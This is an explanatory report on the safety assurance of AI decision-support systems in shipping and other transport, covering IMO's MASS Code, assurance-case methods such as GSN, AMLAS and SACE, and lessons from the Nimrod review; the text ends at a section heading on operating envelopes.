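# Safety assurance of AI decision support in ships and other transport

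## AI advice in ships and other transport, and who approves it

AI decision support is software that uses machine learning or other AI to inform or advise a person, who makes the decision. Ships' officers, pilots, train drivers, motorists and remote vehicle operators all use it, sometimes for decisions where an error can kill. Safety assurance means showing that such a system is safe enough to use, and keeping it safe afterwards. Engineers developed most of their assurance methods for older equipment, such as engines, signalling and autopilots, whose behaviour a designer specifies in full. The designers of a machine-learning model specify its training data and objective, but nobody can work out the resulting behaviour by reading the code.

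### Four examples

On a ship's bridge, cameras and radar feed a trained detector, which marks objects that the officer of the watch may have missed, such as a small fishing boat with no radio transponder. The software estimates the boat's course and speed, forecasts how close the two vessels will come, and displays a warning or a suggested change of course. After detection, the forecast is simple geometry. If $r$ is the boat's position relative to the ship and $v$ is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time $t = -(r \cdot v)/|v|^2$, at a distance of $|r + tv|$. Suppose the ship heads north at 15 knots, and the boat lies 3 nautical miles to the north and 1 to the east, moving west at 5 knots. Then $t$ is 0.2 hours and the distance is zero, so the two collide in 12 minutes. If the software underestimates the boat's speed as 4 knots, the formula predicts a miss of about 360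 metres, which an officer in a crowded strait might accept.

Errors of this size can arise without a dramatic failure. In *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026), Anil Kumar Korupoju, a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, writes that sensors drift out of calibration and transponder data become inconsistent, so an AI system's performance usually declines gradually and the crew may keep trusting it.

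ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, solved it on a computer in advance, and stored the solution as a table of scores. In flight, the equipment looks up the scores for the current geometry of the encounter, and a voice instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off.

A camera-based obstacle detector can alert a train driver to a car stuck on a level crossing. A fast passenger train may need a kilometre or more to stop, so the detector has to spot the car from so far away that it fills very few pixels. Forward collision warning in a road vehicle works at much shorter range. A camera, often with radar, tracks the vehicle ahead, software estimates the time to impact, and a chime sounds when that time falls below a threshold of a few seconds.

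### Advice, supervised action and autonomy

Advice differs from automation in what happens when the person does nothing. Advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. Under supervised automatic action, the machine acts unless somebody stops it. An autonomous function runs within its approved conditions without anyone having to check each action. All three may use the same software. The sensors behind a car's collision warning commonly trigger its emergency brake as well, and Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre that other crews fly by hand.

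DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys them), makes similar distinctions. Its *AROS class notation* has four modes: decision support, remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Decision support is the most common of these on the market, according to DNV's *The rise of autonomous shipping*.

These distinctions are less firm in use. A ship's officer who has 12 minutes can look out of the window, take a bearing and disagree with the display. A pilot who hears an instruction to climb has about five seconds to begin, and procedure requires compliance unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Formally the pilot still decides, but in practice the software has chosen the manoeuvre. Even when there is plenty of time, keeping a human in charge of the decision protects much less against missed detections than against wrong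 advice, because a system that classes an unsafe situation as safe gives the person no recommendation to reject.

### Who approves such systems

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, writes the rules for ships. Its main safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). IMO leaves the approval of ships to the Administration, meaning the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. Administrations delegate much of this work to classification societies.

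A classification society can therefore have two roles on the same ship, applying its own rules for the owner and statutory rules for the government. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) wants a clearer boundary between the two for autonomous ships, because gaps in coverage could otherwise open. Its *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026) also calls the absence of clear requirements the primary obstacle to such ships, because nobody can define what a test should check without specific requirements for the hardware and software.

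Classification societies have gone ahead with their own schemes. DNV acts as a third-party verifier, supporting both the Administration and the company that submits a design. According to Korupoju's article in Cyprus Shipping News, the Indian Register's approval of an AI product can include document review, simulation, commissioning on board and audits in service. The Register reassesses the product after a significant update, a change in operating conditions or a drift in performance, and it requires that the crew be able to restore an earlier validated version. Korupoju reports no results from the scheme, so the article is evidence of what a society asks for but gives little indication of how many products fall short.

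In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets international standards, and authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration certify a design before it enters service. For railways in the European Union, the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority authorises vehicles, and an independent assessment body reviews the risk assessment for significant changes. In Europe, a national authority approves each type of road vehicle before sale, largely against United Nations regulations. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own road vehicles against federal standards, so a new driver-warning system can reach the road without prior government approval, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can force a recall afterwards.

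### Hazard, risk, verification, validation, certification

Approving bodies share a small vocabulary, which IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets out for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. A hazard is a situation that could threaten life, health, property or the environment, such as an undetected fishing boat. Risk, in ordinary engineering use, combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. IMO does not define "risk" by itself in the Code, but it defines "intolerable risk" as a level that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which leaves the Administration and the applicant to set the threshold.

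Verification checks whether a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. If the specification requires a detector to find 95 per cent of small boats at one mile, verification measures whether it does. Validation checks whether the system is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including abnormal and adverse conditions. A detector can pass verification and fail validation because the 95 per cent requirement was too low, or because officers could not read the display at night. In certification, an approving body formally declares that a ship or product meets stated requirements, which adds authority to the existing evidence but no new evidence.

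In both definitions, IMO describes testing as a means "to prove" these properties, which testing cannot do. If a detector misses nothing in 300 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The MASS Code: standing, scope and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS (maritime autonomous surface ship) Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary and creates no liability rules. A ship that passes the Code's approval process receives a MASS Safety Certificate, issued by the Administration or an organisation it recognises. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the Code's legal weight will depend on how far Administrations build it into their approval and certification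 practice, and that this practice may shape what people regard as reasonable conduct before any binding rule exists.

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and to the remote operations centres that serve them. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service, although IMO invites governments to apply it to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. It also excludes passenger ships, including ferries. Morgan (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that IMO has put off deciding whether to include them until it has experience with cargo ships.

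A binding version will follow an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary text works in practice. The Committee's working group ran out of time in May to draft a framework for this phase, so the task passed to the next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Work on the mandatory Code should begin in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

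IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called those dates unrealistic and proposed 2036 instead. The Committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but conceded that it may have to revisit that target. Past delays support the delegations' doubts. According to IACS, IMO's committees agreed in 2021 and 2022 to complete the voluntary Code in 2025 and the mandatory one in 2028. The voluntary Code was a year late, and the target for the mandatory one has already slipped by two years. The earliest plausible date for the mandatory Code looks like 2032.

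### Whether the Code covers decision support

Most of the AI now on ships' bridges gives advice, and informed readers disagree about whether the MASS Code covers it. Kasimatis, in the DNV article *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, counts onboard decision support among the forms of autonomous operation that the Code reflects. Shahbakhsh, in *Inside the MASS Code*, takes the narrower view that a ship may carry decision-support technology without becoming a MASS, and that the test is whether autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces the crew's work.

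Some of the confusion dates from 2018, when IMO drew up degrees of autonomy for a review of its existing rules. One of them was a crewed ship with "automated processes and decision support". The adopted Code defines only autonomous and remotely operated modes, with or without people on board. Its definitions include none of the 2018 degrees, although Morgan describes the Code as covering four of them.

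The Code's wording leaves it unclear whether AI advice makes a ship a MASS. In the preamble, IMO states that enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS, and that the ship must have "autonomous or remotely-operated technology" that augments or replaces crew functions. The classification of AI advice therefore depends on the meaning of "autonomous", which paragraph 4.2 applies to processes or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. Paragraph 4.7 defines a control action as the acquisition of information, its analysis, decision-making, or the implementation of actions. Under these definitions, a detector that classifies a radar echo as a fishing boat without human help appears to be autonomous, even if it only draws a box on a screen. It also augments the lookout, so Shahbakhsh's test would not clearly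 exclude it.

One can dispute this reading, because to "determine" a control action may mean to settle what the ship will do, and a software suggestion does not settle that. The definition of an autonomous navigation system also supports this objection, since such a system must be able to navigate the ship without human intervention, and a warning display cannot.

The later chapters weaken that defence. IMO allows any one of four navigation tasks, including situational awareness, to be autonomous on its own. A ship could therefore have autonomous perception and prediction while an officer makes every decision about course and speed, which in practice is decision support. Voyage planning weakens the narrow reading further, because the system may develop the plan but must present it for the master's approval. A function evidently stays within the Code even when a human can veto its output.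 Elsewhere IMO expects a ship's stability control system to "suggest" changes of speed and course, so the Code plainly covers advice once it covers the ship itself.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) worked from an advanced draft of the Code and doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice when the Code also requires human oversight and control.

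In practice, the application clause will probably determine whether the Code covers an advisory system, because the definitions do not. Under paragraph 2.1, the Code applies only when the Administration considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". On a cargo ship with a normal bridge watch, the officers can meet the existing lookout and collision rules themselves, so an added warning display gives the Administration little reason to invoke the Code. The Administration would have a reason if the owner wanted the display to replace a human lookout at night. If another function already makes the ship a MASS, the advisory software comes under the Code's software principles, which cover software on such ships generally. Two Administrations could still treat the same product differently. Most advisory systems now in service will need acceptance under class rules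 and existing conventions.

On either route, engineers rely on assurance cases, operating envelopes and runtime safety states. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An operating envelope is the approved description of what a ship or vehicle can do and the limits within which it may operate. Runtime safety states are predefined conditions for a ship or vehicle that has lost some capability or can no longer stay inside its envelope, each with a required response. Formal classifier design is a separate approach in which engineers treat the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" as a mathematical function and, under stated assumptions, establish its error rates or prove properties of it.

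## Assurance cases: a written argument that a system is safe enough

A detector that finds 95 per cent of small boats at one mile may meet its specification and still be unsafe to rely on. In the earlier encounter, the ship and the fishing boat close at almost 16 knots, so a warning at one mile leaves the officer less than four minutes. Somebody has to explain why one mile is far enough, show that the test boats resemble those the ship will meet, and explain what prevents a collision with the 5 per cent of boats the detector misses.

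An assurance case sets out that explanation and its evidence. The international standard ISO 15026-1 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) uses this definition to introduce DNV's approach to AI. The word "justified" is important because a crew can be very confident in a bad system.

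### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the detector warns the officer of small boats in time to avoid them". The context specifies the ship, speeds, waters and weather for which the claim should hold. Much of this context comes from the operating envelope. Evidence consists of facts, such as trial results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, treat any claim asserted without support as an assumption. In the small-boat example, "the boat holds its course" would be an assumption.

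They also ask authors to record counter-arguments, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the detector missed a boat that passed 50 metres from the bow. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example because every test boat carried a radar reflector. More trials with the same boats would not resolve this second doubt, however well they went.

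### How a case differs from other safety documents

A risk assessment lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and proposes ways to reduce it. These results belong in an assurance case as evidence, but the case still has to include an argument that the list of hazards is complete and that the proposed measures work.

An inspector using a compliance checklist marks each specific requirement as met or not met. Whoever wrote the list had a safety argument in mind, usually about the equipment of the day, but the list does not include that argument, so an inspector may not notice when it stops applying. Twomey's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, notes that the China Classification Society's 2018 guidelines for autonomous cargo ships require a remotely operated release for the anchor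 chain but give no guidance on what should happen if the ship loses its connection. An owner could therefore meet the requirement with a ship that cannot drop anchor when the connection fails.

A certificate records an approving body's decision. Twomey points out that IACS says class certificates do not guarantee safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness, and that class societies have no control over how owners operate and maintain a ship between surveys.

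*Building an assurance case for assessing novel maritime border surveillance system* compares assurance cases with checklists and compliance matrices, and points to the method's strength in organising information about complex systems. This helps a reviewer, but a well-organised argument can still be wrong, so an assurance case is not automatically better than a checklist.

### Goal Structuring Notation

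Engineers often draw a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle, with the main claim at the top. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, the rule for splitting the goal into smaller ones. For the detector, the strategy might be to argue separately about each class of boat. The splitting continues until evidence can directly show that a goal is met. That evidence is called a solution and goes in a circle.

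Context is written to the side in a box with rounded ends, assumptions in ovals marked A, and justifications in ovals marked J. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in context of". A small diamond under a goal means nobody has developed its argument yet.

Engineers reuse argument structures, called patterns, that have worked before. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that curly brackets in these patterns mark where the writer of a new case must fill in the details of the actual system. They warn that careless reuse can be dangerous.

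The notation does not check the logic, because an arrow only records the claim that one box supports another. Bloomfield and colleagues use a related notation in which each step can carry a "side claim" explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. In the detector example, the side claim would have to be that the listed classes include every kind of boat the ship may meet, including those that are easy to forget, such as kayaks.

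### AMLAS: the case for a machine-learning component

Paterson and colleagues, all at York, developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a trained model. They illustrate it with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

In the first stage, engineers work out the component's safety requirements without yet mentioning machine learning. They might begin with the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles, and divide it by the number of signs on those miles. As an illustration, if one miss per 100,000 miles is acceptable and a car passes 50 signs per 1,000 miles, the system may miss one sign in 5,000. Engineers then allow for braking distance and for the camera seeing each sign in many successive frames. Paterson and colleagues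 conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Meeting a per-frame detection target does not guarantee that a detector finds enough signs. Frames of the same sign share the same glare or overhanging branch, so errors tend to cluster. If testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could reach 95 per cent while missing one sign in 20 completely, which is 250 times the permitted rate in the illustration above. The false-detection limit also depends on the rest of the car, because the decision software has to filter out false detections. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 0.9 per cent produces about 16 of them a minute.

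The second stage turns these requirements into measures suited to a trained model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They require the model to meet this threshold across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting and sign damage, and with up to half of the sign obstructed. Good performance on one requirement can hide poor performance on another in a combined score, so they ask for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

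In the third stage, engineers must show that the data represent the place where the system will work, cover the necessary range of conditions, are accurately labelled, and include enough examples of each class. Rare and dangerous cases are usually the hardest to collect. In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models, and in the fifth they verify the chosen model on inputs not used in training. In the sixth, they check that it still meets the safety requirements once installed in the full system. If it fails at any point, they return to an earlier stage. For example, if the model performs badly at low sun angles, they may need to tighten the robustness requirement and gather more images.

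AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models such as large language models. The method therefore fits a ship's detector but not an assistant that advises the master in free text. The argument also rests on an explicit assumption that the wider safety process gave the component the right requirements.

### SACE: the whole system in its setting

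A second York method supplies much of that wider process. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages. Engineers

1. define what the system does autonomously, where, and in which scenarios;
2. identify hazardous scenarios, including those that result from the system's own decisions;
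3. write a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to control those hazards;
4. derive safety requirements for each level of the design;
5. justify the design at each level;
6. look for failures that the design itself could introduce;
7. deal with operation outside the intended conditions;
8. verify the result.

The second stage differs most from traditional practice, in which analysts spend much of their time on broken parts. A list of component failures would not include a scenario in which a collision-avoidance system turns away from one boat and into the path of another while every component works as designed.

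The top-level claim in the SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE splits this into one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it. A case with only the first claim would not cover a ship that runs into unexpected fog.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they cover work before deployment rather than safety management in service. They wrote SACE for systems that take decisions free from direct human control. Engineers who apply it to decision support have to include the officer in their analysis, because a correct warning may not prevent a collision if it arrives while the officer is on a radio call.

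York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports on its *Maritime* page that the maritime sector is progressively adopting both methods and that an IMO working group received them well in November 2023. The Centre publishes the methods itself, and its statement is about their use, not their effect on accidents.

### A marine example: corrosion in ballast tanks

Ships carry seawater in ballast tanks to stay stable, and the water corrodes the steel wherever the protective coating has failed. A surveyor normally climbs into the tank and grades the coating as good, fair or poor. General breakdown over 20 per cent or more of an area counts as poor, and a tank with a poor coating typically needs an examination every year. According to DNV, surveyors estimate the condition from experience after a close-up visual inspection. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS, 2021) adds that differences in experience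 can make the results inconsistent.

Wei and Chen (2021), at DNV's AI research centre in Shanghai, described a tool to support this judgement. A trained model marks the corroded pixels in an image, and the tool uses depth measurements to convert them into physical area. It needs this step because a patch of rust two metres from the camera fills about four times as many pixels as a patch of the same size four metres away. The tool reports the corroded share of the tank's surface, and the surveyor decides what to do.

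In *An Assurance Case Practice of AI-Enabled Systems on Maritime Inspection*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2023) built an assurance case for an AI corrosion detector. They derived requirements top down, from the inspection system to the machine-learning component, and gathered test evidence bottom up. They also considered how the risk of adopting the tool compared with that of existing or alternative solutions.

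The outline below applies their approach, with illustrative claims and tests. Its top claim is that surveyors who use the tool within its stated conditions pass badly corroded tanks no more often than surveyors who work without it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The images cover the whole tank | Camera positions matched to the tank's drawings | Mud and shadow hide part of the steel |
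| The model marks corrosion correctly | Tests on ships that supplied no training images | The "correct" answers come from surveyors, who disagree |
| The tool converts pixels into area correctly | Panels of known size at known distances | Wet steel disturbs the depth readings |
| The tool flags images it cannot judge | Blurred images and unfamiliar coatings | Some unfamiliar images look ordinary |
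| Surveyors notice bad estimates | Trials with deliberately wrong results | A surveyor who never enters the tank has little to check against |

The second sub-claim looks the weakest. If people label the test images by eye, the test measures how well the tool agrees with those people. If they tend to underestimate rust, a tool that does the same could still score well. Near the 20 per cent boundary, even a small bias changes the grade. Having several surveyors label the same images independently would show how much they differ, and physically measuring a sample of the steel would show whether they share a bias. Both checks cost money, and the second requires somebody to go into the tank, which the tool is meant to make less necessary.

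An accuracy figure alone shows none of this. In a separate announcement, ABS (2021) reported that its own corrosion tool graded more than 600 images of a client's ballast tanks with 98.9 per cent accuracy. If only six images in 600 showed severe breakdown, a tool that missed all six could still score 99 per cent. The ABS tool may be excellent, but a surveyor would need to know how many severe cases it missed to judge it.

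### The MASS Code's approval steps

IMO asks for most parts of an assurance case in the approval and risk-assessment chapters of the MASS Code, but does not require an assurance case there. Chapter 6 sets out five steps for the Submitter (the party seeking approval) and the Administration.

In the first step, preliminary design development, the Submitter describes the ship and its intended operation. The concept of operations (ConOps) is the base document for this and all later steps. In the second step, preliminary design approval, the Administration assesses the design and approves a plan for verification and validation. The third step is testing, simulation and other checks. Once its individual systems have passed their tests, a ship may begin operating during this step under a provisional certificate, in an area and for a period that the Administration specifies. The fourth step is final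 approval, and the fifth is operation.

The steps may overlap. Approval depends on conditions that can change, so if a change in service alters the ConOps, the Submitter should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second. The software might be identical, but the operators now have to divide their attention between two ships.

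In an assurance case, the ConOps supplies the context, the risk assessment identifies the hazards, and the verification plan specifies the evidence to be collected. The Code leaves it to the parties to connect these documents, so a Submitter could produce three sound documents without explaining why the planned tests would reveal the hazards in the risk assessment. An assurance case would require that explanation, and the Code does not prevent an Administration from asking for an assurance case.

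### As safe as a conventional ship

IMO's acceptance criterion is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". Chapter 6 applies this standard to the approval as a whole, and chapter 7 to the risk assessment. The Submitter and the Administration agree on the detailed criteria.

The comparison is intuitively fair, but IMO's instruments do not define a conventional ship, as Twomey observes, and they set no clear framework for acceptable levels of safety. Twomey defines one as a ship that complies with (all) current regulatory requirements, with "all" in brackets because flag states can grant exemptions. This definition covers both a well-run modern tanker and an old coaster that barely passes its surveys.

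Suppose ships of some type have one serious collision per 500 ship-years. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new design does no worse would take about 1,500 ship-years without such a collision, or 150 years for a fleet of ten. If poor reporting means the true rate could be anywhere from one in 250 to one in 1,000, the requirement varies from 750 to 3,000 ship-years. This uncertainty favours the applicant, because a higher estimated collision rate for existing ships makes the new design easier to approve. An Administration that wants new designs to be at least as safe as existing ships should therefore use a baseline from the safer end of the plausible range, or require the applicant to measure the rate.

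Accident records are also a poor guide because they rarely include the times when an officer noticed a problem and fixed it. Removing the officer, or giving the officer a reason to pay less attention, eliminates those recoveries without changing the historical figures.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify the same difficulty across AI in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. Developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing human or automated process that nobody ever certified. This argument can show that the new system is no less safe than the old process, but not that the old process was safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues add that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its conventional equivalent, so even an accurate comparison might not show that the system is acceptable.

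European railway law uses a stricter version of this test. Under its common safety method for risk assessment, a company may judge a new system against a reference system only if the reference has already proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The two systems must also have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. An Administration could reasonably borrow these requirements for the MASS Code.

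For decision support, the useful comparison is between an officer with the tool and the same officer without it. Suppose officers miss 4 per cent of small boats and the detector misses 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 0.2 per cent. If the detector misses every boat that the officer misses, because both struggle with low contrast in fog, the combined figure stays at 4 per cent. It could even rise if officers begin to look out of the window less. Simulator trials that give several crews the same encounters can measure these effects in weeks, whereas collision statistics would take decades.

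### Rules or arguments

Twomey argues that prescriptive rules are no longer enough for autonomous and remotely operated ships, and that owners should instead make a safety case covering the ship, its remote centre, its communications and its services ashore. This is mainly because existing rules were written for ships with a crew. On an ordinary ship, trained people deal with unforeseen events, so the rules never had to specify how. Removing the crew leaves gaps in the evidence, in the allocation of responsibility, and in the period between surveys, when conditions may change.

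The thesis proposes a lifecycle model for finding hazards and building the assurance case. Twomey applies it to navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in a remote operations centre, and loss of situational awareness. A panel of outside specialists reviewed the work, and GE Marine Engine Services gave feedback on a first application to risk interfaces and shipyard planning. Their responses are decent evidence that experienced people find the approach usable. The thesis does not compare accidents on ships approved through assurance cases with accidents on ships approved by rule, and too few autonomous ships are in service for anyone to do so yet.

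The argument is weaker for decision support, because the crew stays on board. Safety cases may also be judged inconsistently, because two authorities may disagree about how convincing the same argument is. Twomey warns of a similar problem with the goal-based MASS Code, which could lead to diverging interpretations. Flag states already disagree about method. Norway, for example, requires a formal failure modes and effects analysis, while the UK requires a risk assessment but leaves the method open. With a rule, the owner at least knows in advance what will pass. Rules probably remain the better choice for familiar equipment such as a fire pump, and safety cases for functions where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be.

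DNV is trying to make assurance cases routine for AI with its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). The 73-page framework applies well beyond shipping. DNV's *AssuranceOps* article describes the process in four steps. The team describes the system, the interests of those it affects and the initial claims, then plans how to support the claims, gathers the evidence, and evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the team changes the system and repeats the process.

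DNV illustrates the process with the claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog. The team might support it by showing that the vision model works in reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust under those conditions. These two points do not fully establish the claim, because the ship must also go slowly enough to avoid what it detects. Reviewers should look for this kind of missing step.

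Several companies usually supply the parts of a ship's AI system, so the practice lets each produce its own "assurance module". Hafver explains that "assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For example, if the model's developer assumes a certain image quality, the camera's supplier has to promise it. Without the contract, both modules could look complete even though nobody had taken responsibility for dirt on the lens.

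DNV (2026) argues that assurance carried out only once is insufficient for AI. Even if a model does not learn in service, its surroundings and sensors change. DNV (2023) made a less defensible argument at the launch, that a conventional certificate, normally valid for three to five years, could become invalid with each data point that an AI system collects. This overstates the problem for a model that does not learn in service, since its behaviour stays fixed until somebody retrains it.

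### Road, rail and aviation

Other industries use safety cases to different degrees, and their rules for AI often do not cover systems that give advice. Paterson and colleagues note that regulations and standards already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

On the road, UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) calls for a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets few numerical pass marks. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more broadly and includes an assurance argument for the AI. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems that would require manufacturers to present a safety case and submit their safety management to an audit. A forward collision warning that uses AI falls within ISO/PAS 8800 but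 outside UL 4600 and the draft UN regulation, because a human is still driving.

Rail has the longest tradition of the three. The European standard EN 50129 prescribes the contents of a safety case for signalling equipment, including reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety. The standard suits equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify, but is less suited to a camera that detects cars on a level crossing. Twomey attributes the success of automated railways largely to their constrained surroundings, which ships lack.

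Aircraft certification relies more on development standards than on a single overall argument. Engineers trace each requirement through the design to the code and its tests. They cannot do this with a trained network, because no particular part of it corresponds to a particular requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the industry, have been working together since 2019 on a replacement process for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still in draft in 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency's guidance treats assistance to a human as a separate category, which makes aviation more explicit about decision support than shipping is.

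Maritime engineers can reuse the structure of these standards more easily than the evidence behind them. A ship may serve for 30 years, as Twomey points out, while the companies and technologies behind automated cars may last only a few. A marine safety case therefore has to include a plan for when nobody can supply the original camera or retrain the original model.

### Objections and the Nimrod review

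On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. This danger had existed in the design for decades, and a careful safety case would have found it. BAE's team left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. Haddon-Cave blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

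The Nimrod accident illustrates most of the objections that critics raise to safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned about this confirmation bias and argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. The organisations involved also came to treat the Nimrod safety case as paperwork, which they wanted to finish more than they wanted to learn from it.

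Defenders of safety cases reply that the method was sound but terribly executed. Haddon-Cave took roughly that view. He kept the method but asked for shorter documents that operators would write and understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases". This defence is only partly satisfying, because a method has a weakness if people can execute it terribly without anyone noticing. The bad safety case added unjustified reassurance, but the fire hazard had existed for decades before anyone wrote one, so abandoning the method would not have saved the aircraft.

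Recording counter-arguments is the most direct way to address confirmation bias. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt that a case should cover, and suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. People writing a case may still choose objections they know how to answer, so it helps to let outsiders raise objections. Bloomfield's team held two workshops for this purpose, with defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany.

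Independent review is hard to get right, and it offers little protection if the reviewer cannot see the test data or is not free to reject the case. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports practical difficulties from discussions with people who would write or audit such cases. Auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to find and the guidelines for writing cases differ. Auditors also need expertise in both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide how their modules work to protect intellectual property.

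A finished case can deserve much less confidence than its individual claims. Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. If they are not, it could be as low as 50 per cent. A reviewer who is satisfied with each step may never notice how much doubt has accumulated. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of confidence as very much a research topic, and in many situations expect a qualitative judgement that the remaining doubts are insignificant. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) goes further and uses probabilistic claims in a safety argument for an underwater inspection vehicle, though in simulation, where the researchers control the conditions. Until such methods mature, a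 case with a few strong lines of evidence deserves more trust than one with dozens of plausible steps.

Updating a case with operating data should catch some of the errors that its authors and reviewers missed. DNV admits that teams often produce cases late, maintain them by hand, and update them only sporadically, so the document no longer describes the system. It proposes linking the case to the software that trains and monitors the model, so that a new release or a detected problem prompts a review of the affected claims. The proposal is sensible but has little operational evidence yet. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and related mechanisms. Many of the studies proposed architectures or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic service.

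Operating data can also leave out the failures that matter most for safety. A detector logs only the boats it finds, so a boat it misses goes unrecorded unless radar, another camera or the crew records it. A ship could therefore send months of reassuring data ashore while its detector missed the same kind of boat every night. To correct the assurance case, the operator has to collect evidence from a source that does not share the detector's weaknesses, and somebody has to compare that evidence with the detector's log.

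## Operating envelopes: the conditions a system is approved for

The top claim of an assurance case holds only in its stated context. Suppose the owner of a small coastal cargo ship wants the small-boat detector to replace the sailor who stands lookout beside the officer at night. The detector works well in clear weather and badly in fog. The owner and the Administration therefore have to agree how clear the weather must be, how fast the ship may go, and who keeps the lookout in fog. Under the MASS Code, what they agree goes into the ship's operational envelope (OE).

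### Envelope, domain and concept of operations

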